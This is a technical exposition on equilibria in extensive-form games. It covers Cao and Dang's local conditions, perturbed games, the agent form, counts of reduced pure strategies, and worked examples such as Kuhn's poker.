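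Another solution is to keep the behavioural strategies and use a more general fixed-point theorem. In 1946, Samuel Eilenberg and Deane Montgomery proved one that covers contractible sets, which are sets that can shrink continuously to a single point within themselves. The L is contractible because all its points can slide along it to (1, 1). Raising y to 1 moves the points on the left edge up to the corner, and raising x to 1 then moves every point along the top edge.

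The same construction works for any player with perfect recall. Every best response can be changed gradually into a single best response found by backward induction, starting with the probabilities at the player's last information sets and working back. At information sets that play reaches, both strategies use only optimal moves, so every average of the two does too. Changing the probabilities at other information sets does not affect the payoff. The strategy therefore remains a best response throughout, and an equilibrium exists even though the best-response sets are not convex.

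### Local maxima and the agent form

With the original payoffs of 1, 2 and 0, continuing is worse than stopping whenever y is below 1/2. A player who always stops and plans to choose bad has the strategy (x, y) = (0, 0). A small change to this strategy keeps y below 1/2, so raising x lowers the payoff, and changing y while x is zero has no effect. The strategy is therefore a local maximum with a payoff of 1, although the global maximum is 2. The same holds for every strategy with x = 0 and y < 1/2.

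A search that starts elsewhere can also end there. Steepest ascent changes x at the rate −1 + 2y and y at the rate 2x, and with very small steps this keeps x² − (y − 1/2)² constant. If it starts at (1/5, 1/5), it reaches the left edge at about (0, 0.28) and stops. It stops somewhere on the left edge from every starting point with x + y < 1/2, a region that covers one-eighth of the square. From points with x + y > 1/2, it reaches the global maximum at (1, 1).

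The loss can be arbitrarily large. If good has a payoff of M instead of 2, (0, 0) is still a local maximum with a payoff of 1, however large M is. Increasing M only shrinks the range of plans for which stopping is a local maximum, to y < 1/M.

In the agent form of a game, a separate agent chooses the move at each information set and receives its player's payoff. An equilibrium of the agent form requires only that no single agent can gain by changing its own probabilities. In the stop-or-continue game, (0, 0) meets this condition because the first agent gets 1 by stopping and would get 0 by continuing, and the second agent never moves. But (0, 0) is not an equilibrium of the game itself, because one player controls both information sets and can gain by changing both moves at once.

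Every local maximum for a player passes this agent-by-agent test. The payoff is affine in each agent's probabilities, so if an agent could gain by a large change, it could also gain by a small one in the same direction. But a point that passes the test need not be a local maximum. At (0, 1/2), neither agent can gain alone, but moving to (ε, 1/2 + ε) raises the payoff to 1 + 2ε².

The problem also arises with several players, as in a three-player example from Cao and Dang. Player 1 first chooses A or B. After A, player 2 either ends the game with L or plays R. After R, player 1 either ends the game with a or plays b. Player 3 chooses Y or N after B or b, without knowing which was played. The table leaves out payoffs that do not affect the player's own decisions.

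| Ending | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, L | 1 | 3 | |
| A, R, a | 2 | 0 | |
| A, R, b, Y | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A, R, b, N | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| B, Y | 3 | | 3 |
| B, N | 0 | | 0 |

Suppose player 1 chooses B and plans a, player 2 plans R, and player 3 chooses Y. Player 1 gets 3. Switching only the first move to A would give 2, and switching only the planned a to b would change nothing. Players 2 and 3 cannot gain either, so this is an equilibrium of the agent form. But player 1 can get 4 by switching to both A and b, so it is not an equilibrium of the game.

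Cao and Dang trace this warning to textbooks by Roger Myerson and Giacomo Bonanno. Myerson's 1991 textbook defines an equilibrium in behavioural strategies as an equilibrium of the agent form whose corresponding mixed strategies are also an equilibrium of the normal form. Cao and Dang object that the normal-form requirement involves a table that often grows exponentially with the tree. Their objection holds if one writes out the table, but checking a given candidate does not require it. One can run backward induction once for each player and compare the player's best achievable payoff with the payoff the candidate gives. The candidate is an equilibrium if and only if these payoffs are equal for every player. The hard part is finding a candidate that passes this check, since an agent-form equilibrium may fail it.

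### Forcing every move to have positive probability

The local maximum at (0, 0) exists because the player never reaches the second decision and so has no reason to plan it well. This changes if every move must have at least some small positive probability ε. The payoff then rises with y at the rate 2x, which is at least 2ε, so the second agent raises y to its upper limit of 1 − ε. With y at this limit, the payoff rises with x at the rate −1 + 2(1 − ε) = 1 − 2ε, which is positive for ε below 1/2, so the first agent also raises x to 1 − ε. The only equilibrium of the agent form is therefore (1 − ε, 1 − ε), with payoff 2 − 3ε + 2ε². For ε = 0.01 the payoff is 1.9702, and as ε goes to zero the strategy approaches the global maximum at (1, 1).

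In any game with perfect recall where every move has positive probability, if none of a player's agents can gain by deviating alone, the player cannot gain by changing several moves at once. The player's realisation weight is positive at all of their information sets, so an agent at one of the last information sets who maximises the player's overall payoff also maximises the payoff from that point on. Given those choices, the agents one step earlier do the same, and so on back to the player's first decisions. Together, the agents carry out backward induction with the lower limit on probabilities as an extra constraint.

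Reinhard Selten, a German economist, developed the theory of such perturbed games. In *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games* (1975), he calls an equilibrium perfect if it is a limit of equilibria of perturbed games as the minimum probabilities go to zero. He proves that every finite game with perfect recall has a perfect equilibrium, and introduces the agent form, which he calls the "agent normal form".

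Perturbation also gives an existence proof that does not use the normal form of the original players. In a perturbed game, each agent controls one block of probabilities and its payoff is affine in that block, so its set of best responses is convex. Kakutani's theorem then gives an equilibrium among the agents, which by the argument above is also an equilibrium among the players of the perturbed game. The strategies lie in a closed and bounded set, so some sequence of these equilibria converges as ε goes to zero. The limit is an equilibrium of the original game, since a profitable deviation from it would also be profitable, after a slight adjustment, in a perturbed game with small enough ε. *Existence of perfect equilibria* (2013) later gave a more direct proof for perfect equilibria, which applies a fixed-point argument without first solving a sequence of perturbed games.

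The repair has two drawbacks. Improvement is slow near the old local maximum, and the final answer falls short of the true optimum. If x = ε and y = 0, steepest ascent raises y at a rate of only 2ε, so y takes time 1/(4ε) to reach 1/2, where continuing becomes worthwhile. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 brings the final answer closer to the true optimum but makes this wait ten times longer.

Perturbation also discards some equilibria. In the game with payoffs 1, 1 and 0, every point on the L is an equilibrium. In the perturbed game, y is at most 1 − ε, so the payoff changes with x at a negative rate, and the player continues as rarely as possible. The only equilibrium is (ε, 1 − ε), which converges to the corner (0, 1). A player who might choose bad by mistake prefers to stop. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi Perfect Equilibrium*, note a further oddity of perfection in the agent form: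 unlike perfect equilibria of simultaneous-move games, the equilibria it selects can use weakly dominated strategies. (A strategy is weakly dominated if another one never does worse and sometimes does better.)

### Cao and Dang's local conditions

Cao and Dang's conditions at each information set resemble those of the agent form, but a strategy profile satisfies them exactly when it is an equilibrium of the game. An earlier characterisation, from a textbook by Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green, used beliefs about where the player is in the tree. But it still required comparing whole plans for the rest of the game, so the payoff function remained nonconvex.

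The new conditions use two behavioural strategies for each player. The first, β\*, describes what the players do. The second, β̃, describes what each player would do at later information sets if they behaved optimally from there on, even after a move that β\* never makes. To value a move at one of player i's information sets, assume that player i follows β̃ at their own later information sets and that everyone else follows β\*. Then β\* is an equilibrium if and only if some β̃ and some beliefs satisfy three conditions:

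- At every information set that play reaches under β\*, β\* uses only moves with the highest value.
- At every information set, whether play reaches it or not, β̃ uses only moves with the highest value given the player's beliefs.
- The player's belief about a history h in an information set I ignores the player's own moves. It equals r₋ᵢ(h) · c(h) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all histories in I. If the sum is zero, any belief will do.

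Cao and Dang call beliefs of this kind self-independent. When play reaches the information set I with positive probability, these beliefs equal the ordinary conditional probabilities, because by perfect recall the player's realisation weight is the same for every history in I and would cancel from the ratio. Leaving the weight out means the ratio still makes sense when the weight is zero.

In another of their examples, player 1 can stay out for a payoff of 5 or enter. After entry, player 2 either ends the game, which gives player 1 a payoff of 7, or lets it continue. Player 3 then chooses A or B, and player 1, without seeing the choice, has to guess it. A right guess gives player 1 a payoff of 6 and a wrong one gives 0. Suppose that player 1 stays out, player 2 would always let the game continue, and player 3 would choose A with probability 9/10. The probability of reaching the guess is zero,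 so ordinary conditional probability gives 0/0, but the self-independent belief assigns probability 9/10 to A. β̃ therefore guesses A, and entering is worth 9/10 · 6 = 5.4. This is more than the payoff of 5 from staying out, so staying out is not an equilibrium. If player 3 chose A with probability 3/4, entering would be worth only 4.5, and player 1 could stay out with any plan for the guess.

### Why local optimality is now enough

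The proof that these conditions imply an equilibrium uses backward induction. At a player's last information sets, β̃ maximises the payoff given the beliefs. At the information sets just before, the value of each move is the payoff from making it and playing optimally afterwards, so the best move gives the highest payoff any plan could achieve from that point. Repeating the argument shows that β̃ is optimal from every information set that the other players and chance allow play to reach.

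We still need to show that β\* does equally well. On the paths that play follows under β\*, both β\* (by the first condition) and β̃ use only moves with the highest value, so replacing β̃ with β\* at those information sets leaves the payoff unchanged. β\* therefore achieves the backward-induction optimum against the other players' strategies, and no deviation can improve on it, even one that alters several moves at once.

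For the converse, let β\* be any equilibrium. Let β̃ agree with β\* at every point that play reaches, and define β̃ elsewhere by backward induction. All three conditions then hold.

In the stop-or-continue game with payoffs 1, 2 and 0, the second condition forces β̃ to choose good. Continuing is then worth 2 and stopping 1, so β\* must continue. Play reaches the second decision, so β\* must also choose good there. This leaves only (1, 1) and rules out the false equilibrium (0, 0). With payoffs 1, 1 and 0, β̃ again chooses good, but continuing and stopping are both worth 1, so β\* may use any x. If x > 0, β\* must choose good, and if x = 0, any y is allowed, so the solution set is exactly the L.

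Requiring β̃ and β\* to be the same gives a stricter concept that Cao and Dang call semi-sequential equilibrium. The three concepts differ even in this tiny game:

| Concept | Solutions with payoffs 1, 1 and 0 |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | x = 0 or y = 1 |
| Semi-sequential equilibrium | y = 1, any x |
| Perfect equilibrium | x = 0 and y = 1 |

In the three-player game with moves A and B, the conditions lead to three types of equilibrium:

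- Player 1 chooses B, player 3 chooses Y, and player 2 would play R with probability at most 2/3. Player 1's plan after R can be anything.
- Player 1 chooses A, player 2 chooses L, and player 3 would choose Y with probability at most 1/3. Player 1's plan after R can again be anything.
- Player 1 chooses A with probability 24/49 and would always follow R with b, player 2 plays R with probability 5/8, and player 3 chooses Y with probability 3/4.

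The limit of 2/3 in the first type comes from β̃. If player 2 plays R with probability q, switching to A and planning b gives player 1 an expected payoff of (1 − q) + 4q = 1 + 3q. When q is more than 2/3, this exceeds the 3 that player 1 gets from B. In the agent form, if player 1 plans a, switching to A appears to be worth only 1 + q, which is never more than 2, so the agent form wrongly allows every q.

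### A direct existence proof

The new conditions also let Cao and Dang apply Kakutani's theorem to the tree without perturbing the game. They work with triples of β, β̃ and beliefs, and define a correspondence that treats each information set separately:

- If play reaches the information set, the new β can be any distribution over the moves with the highest value. Otherwise it can be anything.
- The new β̃ can be any distribution over the moves with the highest value given the current beliefs.
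- The new beliefs are those given by the ratio above, or anything if its denominator is zero.

Each of these sets is convex, because the maximisers of a linear function over the probabilities at one information set form a convex set. The graph is closed because the correspondence allows every distribution at the points where a reach probability falls to zero and the condition might otherwise jump. Kakutani's theorem therefore gives a fixed point, which satisfies all three conditions, so its β is an equilibrium.

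The L example shows how this avoids the original obstacle. Suppose the payoffs are 1, 1 and 0, and we start with x = 0, y = 0 and a β̃ that chooses good. Both first moves are worth 1, so the new x can take any value. Play does not reach the second decision, so the new y can take any value too. The correspondence therefore returns the whole square, which is convex but contains points such as (1/2, 1/2) that are not best responses. This does not matter, because only fixed points have to be equilibria. At (1/2, 1/2), play reaches the second decision and the new y has to be 1, so (1/2, 1/2) is not part of a fixed point.

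Cao and Dang write that existence proofs previously had to use the normal form. This is true of the textbook argument, which uses Kakutani's theorem and Kuhn's theorem, but proofs can also avoid the normal form by using perturbed games or contractible sets. Cao and Dang's proof is more direct than the perturbed-game proof because it doesn't need a limit.

### Numerical tests

Cao and Dang rewrite their conditions as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities and solve it by following a path. They construct an artificial game that depends on a variable t. At t = 1 this game has a single, known solution, and as t falls to 0 the game turns continuously into the real one. At each small step, the program predicts the next point on the path and then corrects the error.

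They tested two versions, a logarithmic-barrier method and a quadratic-penalty method. The first adds t times the sum of the logarithms of the move probabilities to the payoffs. Each logarithm falls to minus infinity as its probability approaches zero, so every move keeps a positive probability until the end of the path. The second subtracts a multiple of the squared distance from the starting strategies. In both versions, each player solves a separate convex problem at each information set.

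Cao and Dang generated ten random games of each size, with whole-number payoffs between −10 and 10, some of which the program replaced with zeros. They ran both methods in MATLAB on a server with two processors. A run counted as a failure if it took more than 43,200 seconds (12 hours) or 100,000 iterations. The table shows average times for some of the sizes. The numbers of endings follow from the structure of the trees.

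| Players | Information sets | Endings | Logarithmic barrier | Quadratic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 200 | 157 s | 2,299 s |
| 3 | 4 | 1,250 | 1,043 s | 13,149 s |
| 4 | 10 | 60 | 230 s | 3,066 s |
| 5 | 12 | 120 | 1,619 s | 19,276 s |
| 7 | 16 | 480 | 21,856 s | failed |
| 2 | 32 | 64 | 469 s | 5,317 s |
| 2 | 128 | 256 | 7,645 s | failed |

Wherever both methods have an average time, the logarithmic barrier was about 5 to 32 times faster. Cao and Dang conclude that the logarithmic barrier can handle large games with many players, but the trees they tested are small. The seven-player games have 480 endings and took about six hours on average, and the two-player games with 256 endings took about two hours.

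The experiments compare the two new methods only with each other. They include no times for a normal-form or sequence-form method on the same games, so they give no evidence that solving the local conditions is faster than the approaches it is meant to replace.

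## How many pure strategies a tree produces

The normal form replaces a player's separate choices at each information set with a single choice among pure strategies, each of which specifies one move for every information set. This makes the payoff linear, but even a small tree can have billions of pure strategies.

### Why mixed strategies make the payoff linear

Suppose the other players' strategies stay fixed, and let U(s) be player i's expected payoff from following the plan s. Every probability inside U(s) belongs to chance or to another player, because the plan already settles all of player i's moves. If player i draws each plan s with probability μ(s), the expected payoff is

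uᵢ(μ) = Σ μ(s) · U(s), summed over all of player i's plans s.

Each term is a constant times one of player i's own probabilities, so the payoff is linear in μ and therefore concave.

*Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games* (von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman, 2002) shows that realisation weights are also linear in these probabilities. In the stop-or-continue game, the weight of "continue, good" is the single variable μ(continue, good) instead of the product xy.

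Behavioural strategies correspond to only some of the mixed strategies. In the stop-or-continue game, the multiplication rule from Kuhn's theorem, which *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) also uses, always gives a mixed strategy that satisfies

μ(stop, good) · μ(continue, bad) = μ(stop, bad) · μ(continue, good),

because both sides equal x(1 − x)y(1 − y). This equation describes a curved surface inside the set of all mixed strategies. The behavioural strategies (0, 0) and (1, 1/2) both lie on the surface. A coin toss between them puts 1/2 on "stop, bad" and 1/4 on each of the two plans that continue. It lies off the surface, since the left side of the equation is 0 and the right side is 1/8. The payoff is linear on the full set of mixed strategies, and it curves in x and y only because these coordinates follow a curved surface.

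With two players, the expected payoff still multiplies one player's probabilities by the other's. Von Stengel writes it as xᵀAy, where A is the table of payoffs and x and y are the two mixed strategies. When y is fixed, the payoff is linear in x, so finding a best response is a linear program, the simplest kind of convex optimisation problem.

### Counting every plan

A pure strategy specifies one move at each of the player's information sets, in any combination, so the number of pure strategies is the product of the numbers of moves at those sets. Ten information sets with two moves each give 1,024 pure strategies, twenty give 1,048,576, and thirty give more than a billion. A behavioural strategy needs only one probability per move, so its size is the sum of the numbers of moves, which is 20, 40 and 60 in these three cases.

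*Baseball, An Extensive-Form Game-Theoretic Duel* (2026) applies the product formula to a contest between a pitcher and a batter. The tree branches about 32 ways in each pitch cycle and has up to six cycles, so each player has on the order of 32⁶ information sets, or about 1.07 billion. The paper estimates on the order of 8 to the power 32⁶ pure strategies for the pitcher and 2 to the power 32⁶ for the batter. The batter's number has about 323 million digits.

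### Leaving out moves the player has ruled out

Many plans, such as "stop, good" and "stop, bad", differ only in moves the player will never get to make. *Game Theory Explorer* (2014) defines a *reduced* plan as one that specifies no move at an information set that one of the player's own earlier moves makes unreachable. The stop-or-continue game has four plans but only three reduced plans: "stop", "continue, good" and "continue, bad".

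Under perfect recall, each information set comes directly after exactly one sequence of the player's own moves. Two information sets are *parallel* if they come after the same sequence, so that the player's own moves do not determine which of them play will reach. Let N(σ) be the number of ways to complete a reduced plan once it prescribes the sequence σ. Then

N(σ) = ∏ Σ N(σa),

where the product runs over the information sets that come next after σ, the sum runs over the moves a at each of them, and σa is the sequence σ followed by a. If no information set comes next, N(σ) = 1. The total number of reduced plans is N(∅), where ∅ is the empty sequence.

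The formula adds the counts for different moves because the player makes only one of them, and a plan includes instructions only for what follows that move. It multiplies the counts for parallel information sets because a plan must cover all of them, and any choice at one can be combined with any choice at another.

*Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* (2022) proves a more general version in which each sequence is assigned a number. Setting every number to 1 gives the count of pure strategies. The calculation handles each sequence once, so it is fast even when the count is very large. Some learning algorithms use this.

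An unreduced plan also specifies what to do after the moves it does not make. At each information set, the formula therefore multiplies the number of moves by the *product* of the counts after every move, instead of adding those counts. In the stop-or-continue game this gives 2 · 1 · 2 = 4 plans instead of 1 + 2 = 3.

In a small tree from Farina, player 1 first chooses between two moves. One move leads to two parallel information sets with two moves each, and the other leads to a single information set with three moves. Player 1 has 2 · 2 · 2 · 3 = 24 unreduced pure strategies and 2 · 2 + 3 = 7 reduced ones.

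The effect of the reduction depends on how the information sets follow one another. In an example from *Game Theory Explorer*, player 1 has 8 plans and player 2 has 16. Von Stengel's *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* introduces the reduced form with a different game that has the same numbers of plans.

| Game | Player | All plans | Reduced plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Game Theory Explorer* | 1 | 4 · 2 = 8 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5 |
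| *Game Theory Explorer* | 2 | 2 · 2 · 2 · 2 = 16 | 2 · 2 · (1 + 2) = 12 |
| *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* | 1 | 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 | 2 · (1 + 2) = 6 |
| *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* | 2 | 4 · 2 · 2 = 16 | 2 + 1 + 2 + 1 = 6 |

Both games start with a table of 8 · 16 = 128 cells. Reduction leaves 60 cells in the *Game Theory Explorer* example and 36 in von Stengel's.

### One choice followed by many parallel ones

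Suppose a player picks one of two doors. Behind either door, chance draws one of k signals, and the player sees the signal and then goes left or right. The player has 1 + 2k information sets, one for the doors and k parallel ones behind each door, and each has two moves.

- The number of plans is 2 to the power 1 + 2k.
- A reduced plan picks a door and covers only the k signals behind it. There are 2ᵏ ways to do this for each door, so the number of reduced plans is 2ᵏ + 2ᵏ, or 2 to the power k + 1.
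- The player's sequences are the empty one and one more for each move at each information set, which makes 1 + 2(1 + 2k) = 4k + 3.

| k | Endings | All plans | Reduced plans | Sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 12 | 128 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 20 | 2,048 | 64 | 23 |
| 10 | 40 | 2,097,152 | 2,048 | 43 |
| 20 | 80 | 2,199,023,255,552 | 2,097,152 | 83 |

For k = 10, the reduction removes more than 99.9% of the plans. But it only roughly halves the exponent, so the number of reduced plans still doubles with each additional signal. There are as many reduced plans at k = 20 as unreduced plans at k = 10. For k = 1 and k = 2, there are fewer reduced plans than sequences, so listing plans can be more compact in a very small tree.

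### Nested and parallel information sets

A player's L information sets, each with two moves, can for example be nested or parallel. In the nested arrangement, the player carries on or gives up at each information set and reaches the next one only by carrying on. In the parallel arrangement, which von Stengel uses to illustrate exponential growth, an opponent first picks one of the L information sets, and the player sees the choice and then goes left or right.

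Both arrangements have 2^L plans and 2L + 1 sequences. With nested information sets, a reduced plan specifies only where the player gives up, if anywhere, so there are L + 1 reduced plans. With parallel ones, the player moves only once in any play of the game, and that move can't rule out another information set, so every plan is already a reduced plan.

| L | All plans | Reduced plans, nested | Reduced plans, parallel |
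|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

More generally, if a player has no parallel information sets, the recursion only adds counts, so there are never more reduced plans than sequences. For example, a player who makes four binary choices in a row, with no chance moves and no opponents, has 15 information sets if every choice leads to a new one. The player then has 32,768 plans but only 16 reduced plans, one for each ending.

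The exponential growth that remains after reduction therefore comes from parallel information sets. Von Stengel notes that these arise in particular when a player learns something about another player's earlier move. Learning the result of a chance move has the same effect. In both cases the player can observe more, so a plan has to cover more situations.

The reduced count's growth rate depends on how the tree mixes nested and parallel information sets. The count is exponential in the number of endings in the parallel arrangement above, but exponential only in the square root of the tree's size in the trees that von Stengel and colleagues tested.

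*Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* also gives an upper bound of A to the power q on the number of reduced plans, where A is the largest number of moves at any of the player's information sets and q is the largest number of sequences, including the empty one, that a plan prescribes. For the two doors with k = 10, a plan prescribes the empty sequence, one door and ten moves behind it, so the bound is 2¹² = 4,096, twice the true count. For 20 nested information sets, the bound is 2²¹ = 2,097,152, although there are only 21 reduced plans. The bound is close when most of the information sets in a plan are parallel, but very loose when they are nested.

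Nested and parallel information sets have opposite effects on the two problems, non-concave payoffs and large normal forms. When the sets are nested, the payoff can be a product of L probabilities, which is far from concave for large L, but the reduced table has only L + 1 rows. When they are parallel, all the information sets are initial, so the payoff is already affine in the behavioural probabilities. Converting this player's choice to normal form then only increases the number of probabilities from 2L to 2^L.

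### Kuhn's poker

In Kuhn's three-card poker, each player has six information sets with two moves each, and so 2⁶ = 64 plans.

Player 1 has three options with each card: bet, check and then fold to a bet, or check and then call. Chance decides which of the three cards player 1 gets, so a plan must specify an option for each one. This gives 3 · 3 · 3 = 27 reduced plans.

Player 2 holds one of three cards and faces either a check or a bet, which makes six situations. Since player 2 moves only once in each play, no choice in one situation rules out reaching another, and all 64 plans remain after reduction. Farina gives the same counts, 27 for player 1 and 64 for player 2.

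Von Stengel's slides instead give 13 information sets and 8,192 strategies for Kuhn's game. Since 8,192 is 2¹³, this figure appears to count both players' choices together. Under the rules above, the two players have 12 information sets in total, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations.

The number of plans grows quickly with the size of the deck. With n different cards, player 1 has 3ⁿ reduced plans and player 2 has 4ⁿ, while the tree has 5n(n − 1) endings. With 13 cards, player 1 has about 1.6 million plans and player 2 has about 67 million, while the tree has 780 endings.

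### Multiplying across players

The normal form has one cell for every combination of plans, one per player, so its size is the product of the number of plans each player has. The tree for Kuhn's poker has only 30 endings, but its normal form has 64 · 64 = 4,096 cells before reduction and 27 · 64 = 1,728 after.

Each cell contains an expected payoff, because chance still has to deal the cards. Suppose player 1 bets with a Jack or a King, and checks a Queen and folds it to a bet. Player 2 bets or calls with a King, and otherwise checks or folds. The cell for these two plans averages player 1's winnings over the six deals:

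| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | What happens | Player 1 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | bet, fold | 1 |
| Jack | King | bet, call | −2 |
| Queen | Jack | check, check | 1 |
| Queen | King | check, bet, fold | −1 |
| King | Jack | bet, fold | 1 |
| King | Queen | bet, fold | 1 |

The total is 1, so the entry is 1/6. Every other cell needs a similar calculation. With n cards the reduced table has 3ⁿ · 4ⁿ = 12ⁿ cells, which is about 107 trillion for 13 cards.

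Additional players make this much worse. *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* includes experiments on a three-player version of Kuhn's poker with 12 cards. For each card, the recursion gives the following counts:

- Player 1 can bet, or check and then face a bet in three different situations: player 2 bet and player 3 folded, player 2 bet and player 3 called, or player 3 bet after two checks. This gives 1 + 2³ = 9 options.
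- Player 2 folds or calls if player 1 bets. If player 1 checks, player 2 can bet, or check and then face a bet from player 3 after player 1 has either folded or called. This gives 2 · (1 + 2²) = 10 options.
- Player 3 moves only once, in one of four situations, which gives 2⁴ = 16 options.

Raising these numbers to the twelfth power gives about 280 billion reduced plans for player 1, a trillion for player 2 and 280 trillion for player 3. The table would have about 8 · 10³⁷ cells, each holding a payoff for every player, while the tree has 17,160 endings.

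### What counts as a reduced normal form

Writers use the term "reduced normal form" for at least three different tables.

The recursion above counts plans as one if they differ only at points that the player's own moves make unreachable. This merging depends only on the tree and combines exactly those pure strategies that are realisation-equivalent, so it preserves the probability of every ending.

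Another definition merges plans that give every player the same payoffs against every combination of the other players' plans. *Efficient evolutionary dynamics with extensive-form games* (2013) defines the reduced form similarly, by deleting replicated strategies, and notes that it is still exponential in the size of the tree. Realisation-equivalent plans always have equal payoffs, so this definition merges at least as many plans as the one based on unreachable choices. It merges more only if payoffs happen to coincide. Von Stengel and colleagues therefore say that the two definitions agree "for generic payoffs", meaning all payoffs except those with coincidences that a small change would remove.

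In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens used a stronger reduction, which also deletes a plan if some mixture of the remaining plans gives every player the same payoffs. In their view, such a plan should not affect the solution of the game, because the player can replace it by randomising over the others.

The stop-or-continue game is small enough to compare all three definitions. The table shows how many plans remain for different payoffs from stop, good and bad:

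| Payoffs | Merging by unreachable choices | Merging by equal payoffs | Also deleting duplicates of mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

With payoffs 1, 1 and 0, "stop" and "continue, good" have the same payoff but lead to different endings. Merging them preserves the payoffs but no longer shows which ending occurs.

With payoffs 1, 2 and 0, no two reduced plans have the same payoff. But stopping gives the same expected payoff as tossing a fair coin between "continue, good" and "continue, bad", so Kohlberg and Mertens's definition deletes "stop". A small change in the payoffs does not prevent this. If stopping gave 1.1, it would match a mixture with probability 0.55 on "continue, good". The stronger reduction can therefore give a smaller table even for generic payoffs.

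With one player, a mixture of other plans can easily match a plan's payoff, because any payoff between the best and the worst equals that of some mixture. With several players this is harder, since the same mixture has to match the plan's payoffs for every player and against every combination of the others' plans. In Kuhn's poker no plan can be matched this way, and no two reduced plans have the same payoffs, so all three definitions give 27 plans for player 1 and 64 for player 2.

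Papers do not always specify whether "the normal form" is the full or the reduced one. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Method for Computing Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (2025) uses the reduced normal form throughout but, after a brief notice, calls it simply the normal form. For Kuhn's poker, the full normal form has 4,096 cells and the reduced normal form has 1,728.

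## Many equilibria for one way of playing

Even a normal form small enough to write down often has infinitely many equilibria, although the players have only a few different ways to play. Part of this multiplicity comes from how the normal form describes strategies, and part comes from the game itself.

### Where the extra equilibria come from

Equilibria can multiply for three reasons:

- A mixed strategy can correlate moves at information sets that no single play visits together, such as bluffing with a Jack and calling with a Queen. These correlations do not affect the outcome, so many mixed strategies describe the same behaviour.
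- If play never reaches an information set, the move planned there does not affect anyone's payoff. A whole range of plans can then be part of an equilibrium.
- Different behaviour can have the same payoff. In the stop-or-continue game with payoffs 1, 1 and 0, a player who would choose good gets 1 whether they continue or not.

Not every description of a game suffers from all of these:

| Source of multiplicity | Full normal form | Reduced normal form | Behavioural strategies | Realisation plans |
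|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between information sets | yes | yes | no | no |
| Moves that the player's own moves make unreachable | yes | no | yes | no |
| Moves that other players' moves make unreachable | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Different outcomes with the same payoffs | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Unreached information sets need two rows because either the player's own moves or another player's moves can keep play away from them. If the player's own moves do, the move planned there has no strategic role, and a description can leave it out. If another player's moves do, that player may be staying away because of the planned move, so every description has to include it.

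### Counting the mixed strategies behind one behaviour

In Kuhn's poker, player 1 has 27 reduced plans. A mixed strategy assigns them 27 probabilities that sum to 1, which leaves 26 free numbers. A behavioural strategy has only 6, one for each information set.

Von Stengel and colleagues use a linear map to turn mixed strategies into realisation plans. It takes player 1's 26-dimensional set of mixed strategies onto a 6-dimensional one, so the plan probabilities can change in 26 − 6 = 20 independent directions without changing any realisation weight.

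If a behavioural strategy gives every move positive probability, the multiplication rule from Kuhn's theorem turns it into a mixed strategy that gives every plan positive probability. The plan probabilities can then change slightly in any of the 20 directions without becoming negative, so a 20-dimensional family of mixed strategies produces the same behaviour. For player 2, who has 64 plans, the family has 63 − 6 = 57 dimensions.

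In the reduced normal form, this surplus comes entirely from parallel information sets. Without them, an information set with m moves adds m − 1 reduced plans and m − 1 free behavioural probabilities, so the two counts stay equal. Two parallel information sets with m and n moves have mn combinations of moves, so a mixed strategy over them has mn − 1 free probabilities. A behavioural strategy has only (m − 1) + (n − 1), which is (m − 1)(n − 1) fewer. For k parallel information sets with two moves each, the difference is 2ᵏ − 1 − k, which is 1 for k = 2, 57 for k = 6 and 1,013 for k = 10.

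These numbers apply to behaviour that gives every move positive probability. Equilibria often give some moves probability zero, which makes the families smaller. In equilibrium, player 2 in Kuhn's poker randomises in only two situations, betting a Jack after a check and calling a bet with a Queen, each with probability 1/3. Only four plans are compatible with this behaviour, and their probabilities form a one-dimensional family instead of a 57-dimensional one.

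### A game with three equilibrium outcomes

Von Stengel and colleagues use a two-person game small enough to solve by hand. Player 1 chooses L or R. After R, player 1 chooses S or T, and after S, chance goes left or right with probability 1/2 each. Player 2 has two information sets. Player 2 chooses a or b at the first, which is reached either by L or by R, S and left. Player 2 chooses c or d at the second, which is reached either by R, S and right or by R and T.

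| Path | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L, a | 11 | 3 |
| L, b | 3 | 0 |
| R, S, left, a | 0 | 0 |
| R, S, left, b | 0 | 10 |
| R, S, right, c | 0 | 4 |
| R, S, right, d | 24 | 0 |
| R, T, c | 6 | 0 |
| R, T, d | 0 | 1 |

Hou (2026), in *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria*, gives the reduced normal form. Each cell shows player 1's expected payoff and then player 2's:

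| Player 2's plan | L | R and S | R and T |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | 11, 3 | 0, 2 | 6, 0 |
| a and d | 11, 3 | 12, 0 | 0, 1 |
| b and c | 3, 0 | 0, 7 | 6, 0 |
| b and d | 3, 0 | 12, 5 | 0, 1 |

For example, when "R and S" meets "b and c", player 2 gets 10 or 4 with equal probability, so the entry for player 2 is 7.

Let p be the probability that player 2 chooses a, and q the probability that player 2 chooses c. Player 1's expected payoffs are

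- 3 + 8p from L
- 12(1 − q) from R and S
- 6q from R and T.

Let x_L, x_S and x_T be the probabilities of player 1's three plans. At the first information set, player 2 gets 3x_L from a and 5x_S from b. At the second, player 2 gets 2x_S from c and x_T from d. We can find the equilibria by considering how often player 1 chooses L.

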